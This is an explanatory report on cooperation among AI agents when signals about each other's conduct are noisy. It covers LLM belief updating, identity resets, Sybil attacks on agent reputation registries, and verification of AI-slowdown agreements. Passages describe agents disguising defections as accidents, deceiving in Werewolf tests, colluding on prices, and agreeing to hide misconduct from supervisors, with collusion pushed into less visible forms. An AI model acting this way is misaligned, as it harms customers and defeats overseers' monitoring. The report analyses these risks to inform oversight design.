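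These estimates became less reliable as a game went on. Early updates were close to what Bayes' rule requires, but by round 10 of the repeated games the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial level. The updates also became too small. In the running example, an agent whose log-odds updates were half the right size would multiply the odds of facing a defector by three after a bad signal, instead of nine. In Llama, the probes also recovered the opponent's actions from the middle of a game less accurately than the first and latest ones. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an adversary might exploit this by behaving well at the start and end and defecting in between.

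The models lost more by failing to use what they had inferred. In about 95 per cent of the repeated games, a model would have improved its expected payoff by choosing the best reply to its own internal estimate. Llama achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs. The models also favoured particular action labels, which would be a problem for any strategy that must randomise in exact proportions.

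Belief-free strategies would not require an agent to update its beliefs, whereas long reviews would require it to count old evidence correctly. Sobotka and colleagues tested neither approach. Their fixed opponents did not react to the models' actions, so the models could not gain future cooperation by cooperating.

### Experiments with exact observation

In these language-model experiments, agents saw actions correctly, shared the same corrupted record, or knew only a total. None of the experiments combined a repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signals that are sometimes wrong, so they don't establish how often a language-model agent forgives after a false signal of defection, or whether it retaliates more strongly as signals become less accurate.

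High prices do not prove that sellers strictly punish undercutting, even when sellers can observe their rivals' prices exactly. In Lee's simulated markets, four sellers run by language models saw all the prices from the last 20 rounds. Markets made up entirely of Claude or Gemini agents captured 79 and 72 per cent of the extra profit available from a monopoly price, compared with 24 per cent for DeepSeek and none for GPT. All were small, inexpensive models with reasoning set to the minimum. In mixed markets, Gemini's prices were high, but once prices had settled, it lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

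Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with GPT-5.2. The design followed Dvorak and Fehrler's, but without errors in the signals. People cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds without communication, 84 per cent with one chat before each game and 85 per cent with a chat before every round. The AI usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little to resolve by talking further. In Dvorak and Fehrler's noisy games between people, false signals of defection gave partners something to discuss. Anwar and Georgalos did not test whether people would also need to keep talking to an AI partner if each side sometimes received a false signal about the other.

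## Changing what AI agents can observe about each other

The strategies in the earlier sections assume that two players keep meeting, know how often signals are wrong, cannot influence the errors, can randomise reliably and understand each other's strategy. Whether these assumptions hold for AI agents depends on how developers build the agents and what records their platforms keep.

### Where the assumptions can fail

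Agents can punish an offender only if they can recognise it, which requires a lasting identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good reputation attracts business. At any time, the agent can take some of the value that customers have entrusted to it, abandon its identity and start again. A better reputation increases both what the agent would lose by doing this and how much it could take.

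In the running example, a bad signal under generous tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by about 0.45. An agent that defects and returns under a new name escapes this penalty, so it does better than an honest agent unless taking the new name lowers its payoff by at least 0.40. Partners could treat every newcomer as if it had just produced a bad signal, so that a cheat would gain nothing from a new name. But an honest newcomer would then lose about 0.5 in its first round.

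Ordinary software updates can have a similar effect. A new version of an agent may keep the old name but not the old memory or habits, so past conduct no longer predicts what it will do. If each round brings a 30 per cent chance of such a break, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63. Generous tit-for-tat still works at an error rate of 10 per cent, where it requires a discount factor of at least 0.33, but not at 30 per cent, where it requires at least 0.66.

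The theory also treats errors as accidents, but an agent may be able to disguise a defection as an accident. In the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), an accident can make a state's action more aggressive than intended, and only the model playing that state knows it was an accident. The model can explain what happened or exploit the ambiguity.

Suppose an agent in the running example can disguise its defections as ordinary faults, so that they produce a bad signal 50 per cent of the time instead of 90. Its partner must then retaliate twice as strongly, with an intensity of 0.73, and the average payoff falls from 0.96 to 0.91. If fewer than 39 per cent of disguised defections produce a bad signal, even certain retaliation is too weak to deter them.

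Agents may also persuade others not to suspect them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite a test based on the party game Werewolf in which agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of games. They conclude that agents in open environments, where no authority vouches for strangers, cannot tell a failure of coordination from hostility. They also warn that tests of agents go out of date as the population of agents changes. A platform's published error rate could therefore be wrong within months, and a strategy tuned to an error rate of 10 per cent fails if the actual rate is 15 per cent.

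Randomising is easier to fix. Language models tend to favour particular action labels, but the software that turns a model's output into actions (the *harness*) could draw the random numbers instead. The partner would still have to trust that the harness used the right probabilities.

A shared understanding of the strategy is harder to secure. A company may promise fair dealing, but its agent's behavior depends on how the agent interprets its instructions at the time. Two agents may also interpret a word such as "delivery" differently. One agent could then keep its side of the bargain in every round and produce a bad signal every time. Longer reviews would not help, because this error does not average out.

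### When many agents run the same model

Two agents that run the same model are not fully separate players if one company decides how both behave. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that each instruct many clients and try to maximise those clients' total payoff. In one example, with payoffs equivalent to the textbook prisoner's dilemma, one provider instructs 90 per cent of the players and another instructs the rest.

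The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so it tells them all to cooperate, even in a single round. The small provider tells its clients to defect, because they mostly meet cooperators. On the textbook scale, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, the large provider's clients average 2.7 and the small provider's clients 4.6. This cooperation depends on the provider's objective, because a copy that served only its own client would gain by defecting.

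Shaki and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for the repeated version. Providers see the actions in their clients' games but not which provider advised the opponents. Each provider has so many clients that it can still work out how the population is behaving. The theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, in which a provider might gain slightly by deviating.

### What better records are worth

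Suppose a platform replaces vague delivery reports with detailed records, and the error rate in the running example falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The average payoff from generous tit-for-tat rises from 0.73 to 0.96, so each agent should be willing to pay up to about 0.22 per round for the better records. Cutting the error rate further, from 0.1 to 0.01, adds only 0.04 to the average payoff.

The agents have to know that the records have improved. If both keep retaliating as strongly as the old error rate required, they average 0.86 and lose almost half the benefit.

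Third-party audits could achieve the same reduction by adding independent signals. If nine auditors are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong just under 10 per cent of the time. But nine copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, in which case the majority is still wrong 30 per cent of the time. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which compares systems for trade between agents, warns that evaluators can share models, prompts, tools and sources of information. When they do, more audits are no substitute for auditors that make different mistakes.

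### Shared logs

A log that both agents can read makes their signals public. A fine of 0.89 for each bad entry would then let them earn the full payoff of 1, even at an error rate of 0.3. Public signals alone are not enough, because if the agents used tolerant grim trigger instead of the fine, they would average only 0.35, less than half of what they would average using generous tit-for-tat with private signals.

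Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation keep and cryptographically sign a record of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system link these records. The records would be *tamper-evident*, meaning that other participants could detect later changes. But a signature only commits the signer to a statement, which may be false. An agent that would gain from a false accusation could still record one, so the records need either the incentives for honest reporting described earlier or evidence that neither agent controls.

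The payment systems now in use provide little evidence of this kind. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards and found that none fully guaranteed that approved work met the agreed requirements. Seven offered a limited guarantee and five offered none, including x402 and two other standards that authorise payments without checking the work. A record of payment is therefore poor evidence that the seller delivered.

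Better verification also has drawbacks. Sun and colleagues point out that a sound verifier may be unavailable or too expensive, in which case an honest seller cannot get good work accepted. Detailed logs can expose customer data and business secrets, and an organisation cannot take back data that has reached another company's agent. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that prove a particular claim, such as that a buyer has enough money, without revealing the details behind it.

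### Identifiers in practice

Persistent identifiers raise the effective discount factor because they make an agent's current conduct more likely to affect its future business. The largest public test so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and rating them on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied its use on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 until 13 May. They looked for *Sybil* behaviour, in which someone uses many identities to pose as independent reviewers.

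| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file and a working service address** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Reviewers flagged for Sybil behaviour** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

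According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98 per cent of the feedback records include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold. ERC-8004 also specifies a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design, tested in simulation, in which each agent signs its requests with a private key and has an identifier derived from the matching public key. This stops outsiders without credentials, but an owner who can generate a second key can also create a second agent. Preventing this would require tying every key to a verified person or company, which would reduce privacy. Reid and colleagues report that no widely trusted body issues such credentials for agents, and that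 no deployed reputation system both resists Sybil attacks and encourages negative reports.

Gatta and colleagues consider a financial alternative, in which agents put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. A larger deposit makes cheating less attractive but raises the cost of operating honestly. If the evidence is noisy, honest agents would also sometimes lose their deposits.

Payment networks can link AI agents to customers they already know. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026. Cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and the merchant and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase. The system identifies who is responsible for an agent but does not show whether either side kept its bargain.

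### Disclosing code or policy

Agents could also read each other's code. In 2004 Tennenholtz showed how this can support cooperation even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program. This is called *program equilibrium*, and it needs no signals about past conduct.

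For a language-model agent, however, the relevant program includes the model, its instructions and the harness, and a partner that reads all of them may still be unable to predict what the agent will do. The partner must also know that the agent is running the disclosed version. Sun and colleagues describe methods that use protected hardware to link test results to the model that is answering. Full assurance would also require that the rest of the agent's configuration match and that the test results still be current.

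Disclosing only the policy is less demanding, and could tell each agent which strategy the other is using. Its safety depends on the policy. An agent that announces it will ignore isolated bad signals gives its partner an incentive to cheat occasionally. Announcing generous tit-for-tat creates no such incentive, because every reply to that strategy earns the partner the same payoff. Disclosing the policy does not remove the noise, because the partner still cannot see which signals the agent received.

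### Cooperation against customers and overseers

Any tool that helps two agents keep an agreement also helps them keep one at someone else's expense. If the players in the running example are rival sellers, the 0.22 per round they gain from better records may come from their customers. Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other about their current and planned prices and sales, because such information would help a cartel like Stigler's detect secret price cuts.

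Sellers may not need to communicate to collude. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Companies usually benefit when their agents collude, so they have little reason to look for collusion. Agents could also agree to hide misconduct from the people who supervise them, and a shared record might help each agent check that the other had kept quiet.

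Platforms can reduce this danger by choosing who sees which records. A buyer and a seller both need to know whether a delivery arrived, but rival sellers do not need to see each other's individual sales. Reid and colleagues recommend that the marketplace collect data from all participants, look for synchronised price changes and suspend agents that appear to collude. They also suggest monitoring agents' messages and written reasoning, but warn that training agents to avoid suspicious messages may push them towards less visible collusion.

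### Agreements that rest on imperfect alarms

AI developers face a similar problem when they consider slowing down. In July, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The theory suggests that such an agreement needs both monitoring and consequences for violations.

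Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives an exact condition for an agreement that ends permanently at the first alarm. Let *G* be the one-round gain from a breach, *v* the gain per round from everyone complying instead of nobody complying, and ψ the probability that a breach sets off a public alarm. If alarms are never false, the agreement is an equilibrium when, for every party,

*G*/*v* ≤ ψδ/(1 − δ).

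With the payoffs and discount factor of the running example, ψ only has to be 4 per cent if there are no false alarms. If an alarm sounds in 5 per cent of rounds in which everyone complies, a breach must set one off about 11 per cent of the time. Even then the agreement is worth only 0.69 per round, because a false alarm will often end it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to two countries that have paused AI development. In Gan's illustrative example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being answered in time, and 1 if both race. If the other country discovers the breach in time, it resumes development and both get the racing payoff. Cheating therefore does not pay if the probability *p* of timely discovery satisfies

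2.5 ≥ 1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent. At that level most secret advances would still succeed, but the risk of discovery would cancel the expected gain.

Inspectors have less time to detect secret development as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years of compliance it would need less than six. Inspectors must therefore work faster, which costs more, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit of the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast how long a real agreement would last.

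Gan also assumes that every reported breach is real. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a false report would end a pause that both countries were honouring, the required probability of discovery would rise from 32 to 39 per cent, and the expected benefit of the agreement, before monitoring costs, would fall by a tenth.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers responses to inconclusive evidence. Inspectors could investigate the suspicious site or organisation to get a new signal before anyone imposes a penalty. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, or impose it only with some probability, so that a country could not hide a serious violation among many ambiguous ones. Tolerant grim trigger follows the same principle.

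Better evidence would reduce the need for such compromises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses counting AI chips through inspections and re-running computations to confirm what a country used the chips for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would rely on tracking chips and verifying their use. But inspections can reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this danger helps explain why arms control is rare, but leaves the danger out of the model, in which the only downside of monitoring is the resources it uses.
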